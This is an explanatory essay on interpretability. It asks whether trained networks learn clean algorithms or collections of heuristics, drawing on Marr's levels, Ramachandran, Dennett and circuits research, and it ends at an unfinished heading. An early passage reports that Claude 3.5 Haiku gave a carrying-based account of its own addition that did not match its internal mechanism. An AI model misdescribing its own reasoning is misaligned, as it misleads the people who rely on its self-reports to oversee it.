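# Whether trained neural networks implement clean algorithms or collections of heuristics

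## The question and Marr's three levels

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Programmers don't choose these numbers; an automatic training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the network's answers are good. Training doesn't produce an explanation of how the network performs its task. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find one, but they disagree about what kind to expect. Some expect compact general procedures like those in a textbook. Others expect a great many narrow rules, each right some of the time, whose combined output is mostly correct. Still others reject the choice between the two. The disagreement matters in practice because knowing that a network follows a general procedure makes it possible to predict its answers on inputs nobody has tried, while knowing only that it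 follows many narrow rules allows much less prediction.

Addition is a simple example of the difference. A schoolchild who adds 36 and 59 starts on the right. Six and nine make 15, so she writes 5 and carries 1; then 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, and the total is 95. Someone else might do two easier things side by side, roughly estimating that the total is somewhere from 88 to 97 and recalling that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95.

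If a network outputs 95, we cannot tell from the answer alone which method produced it. Asking a language model (a network trained to continue text) how it got the answer does not help much either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, adds numbers using parallel paths much like the estimate and the remembered last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without any such guide.

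Mistakes are better evidence of which method was used. A child who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95, and she makes that mistake only when the last digits add up to ten or more. An estimate that is too low can also give 85, but one that is too high can give 105, and estimates can also be wrong for sums like 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. But a network may make too few mistakes to show a pattern, and then a researcher has to look inside it.

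### What there is to look at

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers x that arrive from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight w, adds a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output.

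Training usually means some form of gradient descent. The weights start at random values. The network processes some examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are, and calculus gives the rate at which the loss L would change if each weight changed slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions the loss is low. This procedure doesn't specify carrying or estimating, so if the loss scores only the final answers, any method that produces good answers can achieve a low loss.

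The language models in this dispute are mostly transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and output one new token at a time. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptron layers process information within each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). In "36+59=", attention layers have to move information about both numbers to the position of the equals sign before the multi-layer perceptron layers can combine it there.

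A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its activations, for instance that the second number ends in 9. Most units respond to several unrelated features. A likely reason is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features share units. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, note that the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a layer of d units grows exponentially with d, though these directions interfere with each other somewhat. To separate the features, researchers train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. A person or another model must then work out what each entry represents.

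A more direct tool is the probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from the activations at the equals sign that the sum ends in 5, those activations contain that information. Davies and Khakzar warn that the network may never use the information, and that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn to work out the property on its own, in which case its success reflects the probe more than the network.

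Researchers have to intervene on a network to learn what it uses. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. It can distinguish a network that carries from one that estimates the sum's range, even when both give correct answers. Suppose a researcher has located the activations that deal with the last digits. She runs the network on 21 + 42, which ends in 3 with nothing to carry, and copies those activations into a run on 36 + 59. If the network carries, the last digit becomes 3 and the carry disappears, so the output should be 83. If it estimates, the estimated range is still 88 to 97, so the output should be 93, the only number in that range that ends in 3.

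Patching also helps researchers find circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that account for a particular behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the work into two stages, first isolating the smallest part of the computation that drives the behaviour and then attaching an algorithm to it. In practice the algorithm often came first. As of 2024, Davies and Khakzar knew of no circuit in a full-scale language model that researchers had found without first writing down the whole algorithm they were looking for. This is a handicap here because a researcher who searches only for carrying is unlikely to find the estimate. Lindsey and colleagues instead start with features and trace how they influence one another on a given prompt. They say this gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they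 try.

### The cash register

To say that a circuit implements an algorithm, we need some idea of what an algorithm is and how it differs from the machinery that runs it. That idea usually comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) separates three levels at which one has to understand any information-processing device. His example was a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what the device computes and why that function suits the task. A cash register adds. It adds, and does not multiply, because of what shoppers expect of a bill:

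1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with an item costs the same as the item.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference either.
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr's claim that these conditions define addition, which he calls a mathematical theorem, is too strong if taken literally. Suppose a register handles whole-number prices below 100 and rolls over from 99 to 0, so that it adds modulo 100. It obeys all four rules, but it charges 20 for two items at 60 each. Another rule, such as that adding an item never lowers the bill, would exclude it. The error doesn't undermine Marr's example, but researchers who study a network can make the same mistake, because several functions can share all the properties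 they thought to check.

The algorithmic level describes which representations the device uses and which steps transform them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each system makes some information explicit and the rest harder to see. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals and powers of two usually aren't, while the reverse is true in binary. The choice of representation also limits the choice of algorithm. Carrying from right to left works on Arabic numerals because each column stands for a power of ten, and Roman numerals have no such columns. Several algorithms can still use the same representation. Marr's register starts with the least significant digits and carries, but the estimate with a remembered last digit also works on Arabic numerals.

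The implementation level is the physical one. A child with a pencil and a cash register with transistors may follow the same algorithm, though they carry it out in very different materials. Marr also gives the example of a standard tic-tac-toe algorithm that cannot lose, which W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children. For a trained network, the implementation level covers its weights, units and architecture. Marr considered the three levels only loosely coupled.

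Marr also had a way to tell algorithms apart without looking inside the system, by observing how they fail when pushed to their limits or denied information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two algorithms for stereo vision, which matches the images from the two eyes. Both algorithms had the same computational theory. Marr concluded, mostly from experiments on human perception, that the brain does not use the first and uses something roughly like the second.

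### Whose algorithm?

Unlike a cash register, which has one obvious algorithm, a machine-learning system has at least two procedures that could count as its algorithm: the one that trained the network and the one that the trained network carries out. Writers who apply Marr's three levels to machine learning do not all mean the same one.

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, take the engineer's view. One of their cases is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games. Its goal at the computational level is to choose actions that maximise reward. The algorithmic level is Q-learning, the rule the system uses to improve its estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. The neural network belongs to the implementation level, as one of the parts engineers use to carry out Q-learning. But when Hamrick and Mohamed analyse an image-processing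 network by itself, they place its architecture at the algorithmic level and the computer chips at the implementation level. The algorithmic level is therefore not always the learning rule, though in both cases it holds something that the designers chose and could look up in their own code.

Hamrick and Mohamed wanted to stop people arguing past one another, and Marr's levels work well for that. For example, one complaint about DQN is that it does not really know what a paddle is in the game Breakout. They point out that this might be an objection to the goal, which rewards points without reference to objects, or to the kind of network, which may handle discrete objects badly. It could also mean that this particular trained network has no internal representation of a paddle, a claim that no design document can settle.

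Davies and Khakzar apply the levels to the trained network for this reason. In their view, the earlier analysis is useful for questioning design decisions but doesn't address what a network represents or which algorithm it has learned. They add that the levels apply only trivially to a trained network until someone interprets it. One can always call the activations its representations and the forward pass its algorithm, but that is true of every network. They divide interpretation into a semantic part (which properties the network represents) and an algorithmic part (which operations it performs on them). *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related distinction between the algorithmic structure that all networks of one design share and the algorithm in one particular set of learned weights. Two networks with the same architecture and training rule could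 add numbers in different ways.

| Level | Cash register, after Marr | DQN, after Hamrick and Mohamed | Trained network that adds, after Davies and Khakzar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Addition, because it fits the rules of shopping | Choosing actions that maximise reward | A function from pairs of numbers to answers, presumably addition |
| Algorithmic | Arabic numerals; carrying from right to left | Q-learning | Unknown until someone discovers it |
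| Implementation | Gears or transistors | Network architecture, optimiser and other software choices | Weights, units, architecture |

The dispute over clean algorithms and heuristics concerns the last column.

Research methods are harder to assign to a level than systems are. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) match different methods to each level. At the computational level, they reason from the training objective. Language models are trained to predict the next token, so they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. As expected, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. For the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues recommend the methods of cognitive psychology, such as studying patterns of error and judgments of similarity. They place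 activation patching, circuits and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, as the counterpart of neuroscience.

Others sort these methods differently. Davies and Khakzar count circuits as algorithmic interpretation. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) put the reverse-engineering of algorithms at the algorithmic level and the manipulation of circuits at the implementation level, while *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) says that work on circuits and activations "shines at the implementation level". Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels. Assigning levels to claims instead of methods, as He and colleagues also suggest, removes most of the difficulty. The claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically is at the computational level. The claim that it first locates the subject, then determines whether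 the subject is singular or plural, then picks the matching verb is at the algorithmic level. The claim that a given set of neurons encodes singular and plural is at the implementation level. One patching experiment can support both the algorithmic claim and the implementation claim.

### What counts as clean

In Marr's terms, an algorithm is any procedure that turns the input representation into the output representation. Every trained network therefore implements an algorithm, even if it only adds up the votes of a thousand narrow heuristic rules. People can sensibly disagree about what kind of procedure a network implements, and about whether it computes the function they assume it computes.

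The second disagreement, over which function a network computes, is easy to overlook. A network that has seen only sums of two-digit numbers might compute addition, or it might compute a function that matches addition up to 99 + 99 and differs for larger sums. GPT-4's letter counts depended on how common the answer was, which is irrelevant to counting. Still, a description at the computational level can be useful even if the mechanism doesn't match it exactly. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a system of symbols and rules may correctly describe the problem people solve, while something closer to a neural network solves it by approximating the rules extremely well but not perfectly. By that standard, "it adds" could be a good description of a network that has no exact method for adding.

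A clean algorithm is a procedure that a person can state in a few general steps, without listing cases, and that gives the right answer for every input in the task's domain. A heuristic is a simple rule that applies to a limited class of inputs and favours some answers without guaranteeing the right one. A bag of heuristics is many such rules whose separate contributions add up to an answer, with no overall procedure ordering them.

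These definitions suggest three tests: how long the procedure is when written out in full, over what range of inputs it stays correct, and whether later steps need the results of earlier ones. Carrying does well on all three, because it takes a few lines to state, it works for numbers of any length, and each column needs the carry from the column to its right. A network would be a bag of heuristics by all three tests if it added using several hundred rules such as "if both numbers are above 70, favour answers above 140" and output the total with the most votes. The list of rules would be long, the answer would be wrong whenever a wrong total got the most votes, and the rules could run in any order.

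The estimate with a remembered last digit falls between them. Its description is short. It needs a table of one-digit sums, but so does carrying, so needing a table doesn't rule out a clean algorithm. Its range depends on the task. For two-digit numbers the method is exact, provided that the estimate always narrows the total to ten consecutive numbers that include the right one. For ten-digit numbers the estimate must still narrow the total to ten candidates, so it has to be almost as precise as the answer. The method therefore has enough range if the task is adding two-digit numbers, but very probably not if the task is adding numbers of any length. On dependence it looks like a collection of heuristics, because neither path uses the other's result and the two are combined only at the end. Each path is also a heuristic on its own. For instance, the rule that last digits of 6 and 9 give a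 last digit of 5 leaves twenty possible totals between 0 and 198.

Researchers' own labels vary too. Lindsey and colleagues call the paths they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku "heuristics". In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a different mechanism for three other language models and call it the "Clock" algorithm.

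## Ramachandran's argument that hardware reshapes the problem

Marr's three levels suggest that a researcher should first settle what a system computes and why, then look for the algorithm, and study the machinery last. V. S. Ramachandran, a neuroscientist who studied vision largely through illusions, argued that this order can mislead brain researchers, because a brain may not be solving the problem that an outside analyst would set it. Nobody designed the mechanism inside a trained network either, so his argument is relevant to what researchers should expect to find there.

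### Why Marr started at the top

Marr himself had begun by studying neurons. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum as a memory for motor skills, but it disappointed him because, even if correct, it did not help anyone program a mechanical arm. Similarly, physiologists had found brain cells that responded to hands, but this did not help anyone write a program that recognised hands. Marr compared studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, whose shapes make sense only once we understand aerodynamics.

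Marr was just as critical of heuristic programs. Artificial intelligence researchers had long treated a program for a task as a theory of that task, and they often had to run it to find out whether it would handle a particular case. In the *Vision* chapter *In Defense of the Approach*, written as a conversation with an imaginary objector, he adds that almost all the early network models of stereo vision computed the wrong thing because nobody had stated the problem precisely.

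Still, Marr never claimed that the levels were fully independent. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, since nerve fibres grow one by one in three dimensions. A conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, since its wires lie more or less in a plane. Parallel algorithms therefore suit brains better than they suit computers. When the objector asks whether the levels are really independent, Marr answers "Not really", but he maintains that the task alone determines the computational theory.

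The objector then presses him on the exception. Suppose there are two theories of a process, one far better than the other, and neurons can easily run only the worse one, a "poor man's version". Marr agrees that this could happen and thinks it already has, in the recovery of shape from shading. B. K. P. Horn had worked out how the brightness of an image depends on the slope of the surface. In its simplest form the relation is

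I(x, y) = R(p, q)

where I is the brightness at a point, p and q are the slopes of the surface in two directions, and R depends on the lighting and the material. Each point gives one measurement for two unknown slopes, so a solution needs known lighting, a known material and constraints that tie neighbouring points together. A computer can manage this in simple cases. Marr suspected that neurons could not, except with unreasonable difficulty, and that people rely on simplistic assumptions that are often false.

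Ramachandran still thought Horn's work worthwhile as background for discovering which cruder version people use. But this concedes more than he seems to allow. If neurons implement the worse theory, that theory is the correct description of what the brain computes, and someone who analysed only the task would have chosen the better one.

### The argument and its premises

Ramachandran made his case against Marr in a 1985 editorial, *The neurobiology of perception*, and in a 1990 chapter he called his own position the utilitarian theory of perception. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's summary of the objection, discussed below, is a second-hand account. Ramachandran's own words on these themes appear in *Neural Basis of Motion Perception* (1992), which includes a progress report on his research of 1989 and 1990, and in a chapter he wrote with two colleagues, Churchland, Ramachandran and Sejnowski's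 *A Critique of Pure Vision*. One can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Hardware makes some solutions cheap and puts others out of reach.
2. Natural selection preserves whatever serves an animal's needs well enough.
3. So a problem specified without regard to the hardware or the needs may not be the problem the animal's brain solves.

The texts support some of these steps better than others. Most of the evidence about hardware comes from Marr's own remarks on wiring. In his report, Ramachandran says only that the many two-way connections between visual areas could carry the interactions he had found.

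Churchland and colleagues give much more attention to needs. They ask what vision is for, and answer that it evolved to improve the control of movement, which an animal uses to feed, flee, fight and reproduce. This doesn't require a complete internal replica of the scene. They propose that the brain explicitly represents only what is relevant at the moment, while the eyes jump to a new point every 200 to 300 milliseconds to collect more. They are criticizing a view they call "pure vision", which they admit is a caricature, though they think Marr's approach closely resembles it.

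This charge applies less to Marr than they suggest. He defined vision as producing a description useful to the viewer, and one of his examples is the housefly, which steers with about five rigid, very fast visual systems. Its settings for chasing suit another fly a few inches away, so it will also waste energy chasing a falling leaf or even a distant elephant. It has energy to spare, so the mistakes hardly matter. Marr thought one could still analyse the fly's vision as an information-processing task, as long as one chose a task that the fly itself performs.

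Ramachandran's most distinctive claim is that the visual system seems to solve any given visual problem with "multiple parallel heuristics" rather than one sophisticated algorithm. His reason is that several rough methods working together can cope with the noisy and even camouflaged images that animals meet in nature, not that heuristics need little computation. So the reconstruction above puts too much weight on hardware limits if it is meant to represent his view. His own evidence is mainly that vision has a different job from the one textbooks specify, and that separate mechanisms share that job.

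Ramachandran still sought Marr's kind of explanation. He wanted to identify the heuristics and find out which regularities of the natural world each one exploits. The summary of his earlier article, *The Perception of Apparent Motion*, describes the "tricks" of the visual system as reflecting built-in knowledge of the physical world. Marr also looked for such regularities, but the two disagreed about how many mechanisms exploit them and whether one can work out the mechanisms in advance.

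### Parts with several jobs

Dennett's version of the argument is more general. In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994), he credits Ramachandran and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter with identifying a weakness in Marr's approach. Marr assumes that one can specify the function of vision and that the machinery performs it optimally. Natural selection justifies neither assumption, because it has no preset goals and does not guarantee the best solution.

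In an online commentary on the paper, Edvaldsson (2001) quotes a longer passage comparing what human engineers and evolution produce. Engineers worry about side effects, so they insulate subsystems from one another and give each a single job. Evolution does not insulate parts in this way. Most accidental interactions between them do harm and disappear, but a few are useful and persist, leaving parts with several functions. Dennett suggests that the cortical tissue that stores long-term memories also holds the temporary representations involved in perception and thought. An engineer would probably have built a memory and a separate workspace, but a researcher who looks for these two components in the cortex will not find them.

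Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, reports Hofstadter's argument that programs designed from the top down are too economical to be good models of minds. Every routine in them exists because some other routine needs it. Designing this way requires foresight about the problems to come, which evolution lacks. Dennett adds that time is scarcer than material in nature, so we should expect designs that contain a great many elements, only some of which do anything significant.

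He expected learning to have the same character, and described how it shows up in the neural networks of the 1980s. One unit might be active whenever the subject is dogs, but it isn't the network's symbol for dogs, because the network recognises dogs almost as well after a researcher disables it. Other units show no pattern and seem to be noise, yet the network fails if she disables them and keeps the readable ones. If features share units, as in superposition, a network that looks cluttered when read one unit at a time could be tidy to someone who has found the right directions.

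### Dots that move together

Apparent motion, the movement people see when one still picture quickly replaces another, is a concrete test case. If the pictures are made of dots, the visual system has to match each dot in the first with a dot in the second. In 1979 Shimon Ullman proposed an algorithm that tries the possible matches and, over repeated passes, finds the set with the smallest total distance. It works on a computer using only local information, which showed that a local solution is possible.

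Ramachandran and Stuart Anstis published a display in 1983 that bears on whether people use such a solution. Dots at the top left and bottom right corners of a square alternate with dots at the top right and bottom left. Each dot has two equally close possible matches in the next picture, one beside it and one above or below it. People see both dots move horizontally or both move vertically. Within a single square, this could simply result from giving each dot a separate match, because if one dot moved horizontally and the other vertically, both would arrive at the same corner and the remaining corner would have no match.

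But the display contains several of these quartets at once. Let each square have sides of length s, and let there be n squares, far enough apart that dots never match across them. Horizontal motion costs 2s per quartet and so does vertical motion, so all 2ⁿ combinations have the same total distance, 2ns. Minimising distance gives no reason for the quartets to agree. If each settled independently, with even odds, all of them would agree with probability

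2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ

which is 1 in 8 for four quartets and 1 in 128 for eight. Churchland and colleagues report that normal observers always see the whole set move the same way.

This is strong evidence against independent local matching in human vision, but it doesn't show that the visual system uses a collection of heuristics. Suppose we add a penalty λ to the total distance for each pair of neighbouring quartets that move differently. For any λ above zero, the new total is lowest when the quartets all move horizontally or all move vertically, which are the two solutions people see. The penalty is reasonable, since neighbouring dots in a real scene often belong to the same object. The quartets are an example of a wider class of effects called motion capture, and Ramachandran's own report cites four computational models of it, all from 1988 to 1990.

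A variant is harder to accommodate. Three dots appear in a column to the left of a shaded square. Then only the top and bottom dots reappear, shifted to the right. People see all three move, with the middle one passing behind the square. When the top and bottom dots are removed, people just see the middle dot blink. In an unpublished experiment, Ramachandran and two colleagues played a tone in the left ear when this lone dot appeared and in the right ear when it disappeared. People again saw it slide behind the square.

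The single principle of finding the most probable movement of objects, given everything seen and heard, might still cover all of this. But that is a much larger problem than matching dots, and analysing the matching task would not lead anyone to it. A defender of Marr can fairly reply that Ullman had stated the wrong problem, which is a mistake at the computational level and not an objection to having such a level. Even so, it took experiments on the system to expose the mistake.

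The better evidence for separate heuristics comes from displays in which the visual system produces conflicting results. Ramachandran superimposed moving black spots on a stationary yellow square, against a grey background of equal brightness. The square appears to move with the spots. If the spots keep moving like a conveyor belt, the square appears to move a short way and then jump back. He attributes this to one mechanism that crudely assigns the spots' motion to everything nearby and another that registers that the square's position hasn't changed. A single coherent estimate of the square's position and speed should not produce this effect.

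Redundancy alone is weaker evidence. Bela Julesz made pairs of random-dot images in which neither image contains a visible shape, but a square appears to float forward when each eye views one of them. Marr took this as evidence that stereo vision can work as an independent module. Ramachandran made converse pairs, in which each eye sees a square but the dots in the two images are unrelated, and the square still appeared to float forward. Scientific American presents this as an example of the brain using several tricks for one goal. But an ideal observer would also use both sources of information, so the result shows that the brain has two ways to perceive depth without showing that either is second-rate.

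### Rules for shading

Marr's poor man's version of shape from shading uses the familiar assumption that light comes from above. A grey disc usually looks like a bump if its upper half is lighter and like a dent if its lower half is. The rule fails when the light comes from below, but it may be close to the best anyone can do without knowing where the light is, because sunlight and most lamps shine from above. Horn's equation assumes known lighting. Inferring shape without that knowledge is a different problem, and a rule that is crude for Horn's problem can be a good answer to it.

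Ramachandran's findings about borders are harder to explain as optimal. The shape people see in shading depends strongly on how they divide the image into regions. Illusory contours, the edges people see where nothing is drawn, affect the perceived shape, but borders defined only by colour or texture don't. Colour and texture often mark the edges of real objects, so an observer who made full use of the image would presumably use them. More likely, the early mechanism that extracts shape from shading gets no signal from those borders. Ramachandran doesn't draw this conclusion in his report, but of his results, this one comes closest to showing that wiring limits the computation.

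Another result in the same report counts against his argument. When two moving striped patterns overlap, people tend to see them as one pattern moving in a single direction. Gene Stoner, Thomas Albright and Ramachandran found that this depends on how bright the stripes are where they cross. If the brightness matches what two transparent sheets would produce, people see the patterns slide over each other. Ramachandran hypothesized that the motion system has tacit knowledge of the physics of transparency. A theorist working from the top down could have proposed the same thing.

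### Putting the costs into the problem

One way to keep Marr's top level is to include the hardware in the statement of the problem. Resource-rational analysis, which Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman set out in 2015, asks how an agent should use limited cognitive resources. In outline, the best algorithm a for hardware H is the one that maximises

expected value(a) − cost of running a on H

among the algorithms that H can run at all. Suppose a correct judgment of shape is worth 1, an exact method is right 99% of the time at a cost of 0.30, and a shading rule is right 90% of the time at a cost of 0.05. The rule wins, by 0.85 to 0.69. If better hardware cuts both costs to a tenth, the exact method wins, by 0.96 to 0.895. The heuristic is optimal on one machine and inferior on the other, though the task hasn't changed.

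Resource-rational analysis keeps the idea of optimality but gives up the claim that the task alone determines the computational theory. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, cites resource-rational work as an argument against separating the levels for much the same reason. The analysis also needs independent measurements of resource demands, because almost any heuristic can come out as optimal if researchers choose those demands after the fact. It also doesn't address Dennett's objection that selection doesn't guarantee an optimum, even one that takes resource demands into account.

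Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, distinguish hardware details that constrain an algorithm from those that merely support it. The way engineers treat silicon to make chips is vital to a computer but leaves the choice of algorithm open, whereas limited memory rules some algorithms out. They argue that only a few details constrain the brain's algorithms, including that the brain is a network of neurons, that firing rates can't be negative, and that both activity and strong connections use energy.

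Their clearest example is an artificial network with one hidden layer that must sort four points into two classes. In the x and y directions, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them (the XOR problem). A third coordinate, z, separates them by a gap Δ. When Δ is large, the network learns a general rule, using two hidden units that respond to z. When Δ is small, it instead learns the four cases separately, using one hidden unit for each point. Devon Jarvis and colleagues, who devised the task, explained the switch by which solution the network learns first. Whittington and Dorrell show that a penalty on energy use can produce the same switch.

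Roughly, for a unit that takes z as input to separate the classes by a fixed amount, its incoming weight w and outgoing weight v must satisfy vwΔ ≈ 1. The smallest possible v² + w² is then about 2/Δ, which grows without limit as the gap Δ shrinks. The sum of squared weights in the four-unit solution hardly depends on Δ. So even when the labels stay the same, a limit on the size of the weights can determine whether a list of cases works better than a rule.

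This is much better evidence for the hardware premise than the moving dots, because the experimenter knows both solutions and can control the cost. It is unclear whether it extends to vision, the source of all of Ramachandran's examples. Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated" and say that vision needs much more work, since researchers often don't know the task there, let alone the algorithm.

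Pillow mainly objects to Marr's approach as a research strategy. He argues that it favours the computational level and has worked only on easy problems. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could locate a sound by comparing its arrival times at the two ears, long before there was experimental evidence of such circuits. In object recognition, however, the intermediate representations that Marr worked out for vision proved to be dead ends, and systems that learn from large datasets overtook them. Neuroscientists also discovered grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around, though no computational theory had predicted them.

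Ramachandran makes a strong case against always starting at Marr's computational level, but a weaker one against wanting a computational theory in the end. The builders of a trained network that recognises objects cannot say how it will treat a new image without running it, and Marr made the same complaint about heuristic programs.

In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Tomaso Poggio, who developed the levels with Marr, adds learning above the computational level and evolution above learning. He also calls for renewed attention to the links between levels. He recalls that he and Werner Reichardt, in their earlier work on the fly, insisted on studying all levels at once, an idea that almost disappeared from the later framework. Poggio points out that one can train a machine to recognise objects without knowing which algorithm it ends up using. This is also why the extra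 levels can't settle what a trained network has learned. In a remark printed with the paper, Keith Nishihara suggests that learning has its own computational, algorithmic and mechanical levels. This separates the learning procedure from the procedure it produces.

### Evolution and gradient descent

In another remark on Poggio's paper, Joel Leibo asks whether evolution is just one learning algorithm among others. If it is, Dennett's doubts about reverse engineering should also apply to networks trained by gradient descent, and to a large extent they do. Evolution and gradient descent both modify a working system in small steps according to results, with no plan for the mechanism. Neither isolates the parts from one another, so parts can acquire several functions. Both can also leave redundant parts in place. In a network, if changing a redundant weight barely affects the loss, the gradient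 for that weight is close to zero and training does little to remove it.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to goals. Dennett objects that nobody specified the function of vision in advance, but programmers do write down a network's loss before training. For a network trained only on sums, the loss comes close to specifying addition, at least over the training range. For a language model, the loss specifies predicting text, and addition matters only when it helps with that. Dennett's doubt about whether the function can be specified therefore applies more to language models than to small networks trained on one task, though his doubt about whether the function is carried out optimally applies to both.

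Evolution and gradient descent also search differently. Selection works on inherited variants, and an organism's success or failure doesn't show how a small change to each gene would have altered the outcome. Gradient descent calculates the effect of a small change to every weight and adjusts all the weights together, so it may reach coordinated designs that selection would be unlikely to find. It also acts directly on the weights, whereas genes build a brain that then keeps learning. Training therefore resembles an animal's learning at least as much as the evolution of its species.

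Brains and artificial networks differ most in the resources their solutions use. An animal needs energy from food for every nerve impulse and every fibre. An ordinary network performs the same number of multiplications whether its weights encode a rule for carrying digits or a long list of cases. Programmers can add a penalty on large weights or activations, which Whittington and Dorrell treat as the counterpart of the brain's limited energy supply. They also think that training has its own biases towards simplicity, which researchers understand poorly. The most economical solution for a network may just be one with small weights, rather than one with few impulses and short fibres as in a brain.

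## The view that training finds clean algorithms

One rule that covers every case can require smaller weights overall than a long list of cases, so training that favours small weights may also favour general procedures. Some researchers expect this to happen often. They think training tends to build compact mechanisms from understandable parts, and that a patient person can work out these mechanisms by studying the weights.

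### Networks as compiled programs

They usually compare a neural network to compiled software. A programmer writes source code with named variables, and a compiler turns it into a binary that a machine can run but a person can hardly read. Reverse engineers work back from the binary to something like source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah matches the network's weights to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, its activations to the computer's memory, and its features to variables.

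Olah takes the comparison between networks and programs seriously because nobody can understand a large network by tabulating its behaviour. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The same is true of large programs, but programmers can understand them because the code is far shorter than a table of their behaviour. A network's weights are also a finite description. But a reader can't interpret a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, so researchers first have to split the activations into variables that they can understand separately.

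This is a good reason to want readable weights, but it doesn't show that they are readable. Someone who reverse-engineers ordinary software knows that a readable version once existed. But Olah explains in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that training a network goes straight from an objective to weights, with nothing like source code in between.

The strong version of this view is that a whole trained network is a readable program. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim in these terms, as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). The weak version is only that some behaviours have compact mechanisms, whatever the rest of the network is like.

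The software comparison doesn't require carrying out the strong programme. Neel Nanda, in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that reverse engineers consider it a waste of time to decode a whole program, so they make educated guesses and translate as few instructions as they can. But they can stop early because they already know that the part they skipped is also code.

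### Circuits in an image network

The evidence that launched this research came from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims on the strength of it:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
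3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its claims speculative and compares them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. It offers only anecdotal evidence for universality, the claim that different networks learn similar features and circuits. The evidence is mainly that a couple of simple features turned up in several image networks.

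Their most thorough example is a family of units that detect curves, each at a different orientation. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects a crude curve detector in an early layer to a better one in a later layer. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. At each point along that curve, the later unit is therefore excited when the early layer detects a short piece running in the right direction, and inhibited when the piece runs in the opposite direction.

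To test this reading, Olah and colleagues used only their understanding of the circuit to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand. The handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones, which shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves. The trained circuit may also contain other mechanisms, since they say it has many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

Olah and colleagues say that "meaningful algorithms" can be read off the weights, but not all of these are clean algorithms. For example, InceptionV1 detects dog heads through two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. The pathways run side by side through three layers and inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to either one. This circuit is orderly and easy to follow, but it handles the two orientations as separate cases. Other units respond to fine detail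 on one side and blur on the other, which Olah and colleagues describe as one of several heuristics for finding the edges of objects. A network could therefore consist entirely of readable circuits and still be a collection of heuristics.

Some of InceptionV1 is also hard to interpret. One unit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. If a unit that represents five features feeds another that represents five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

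### Learning as a search for programs

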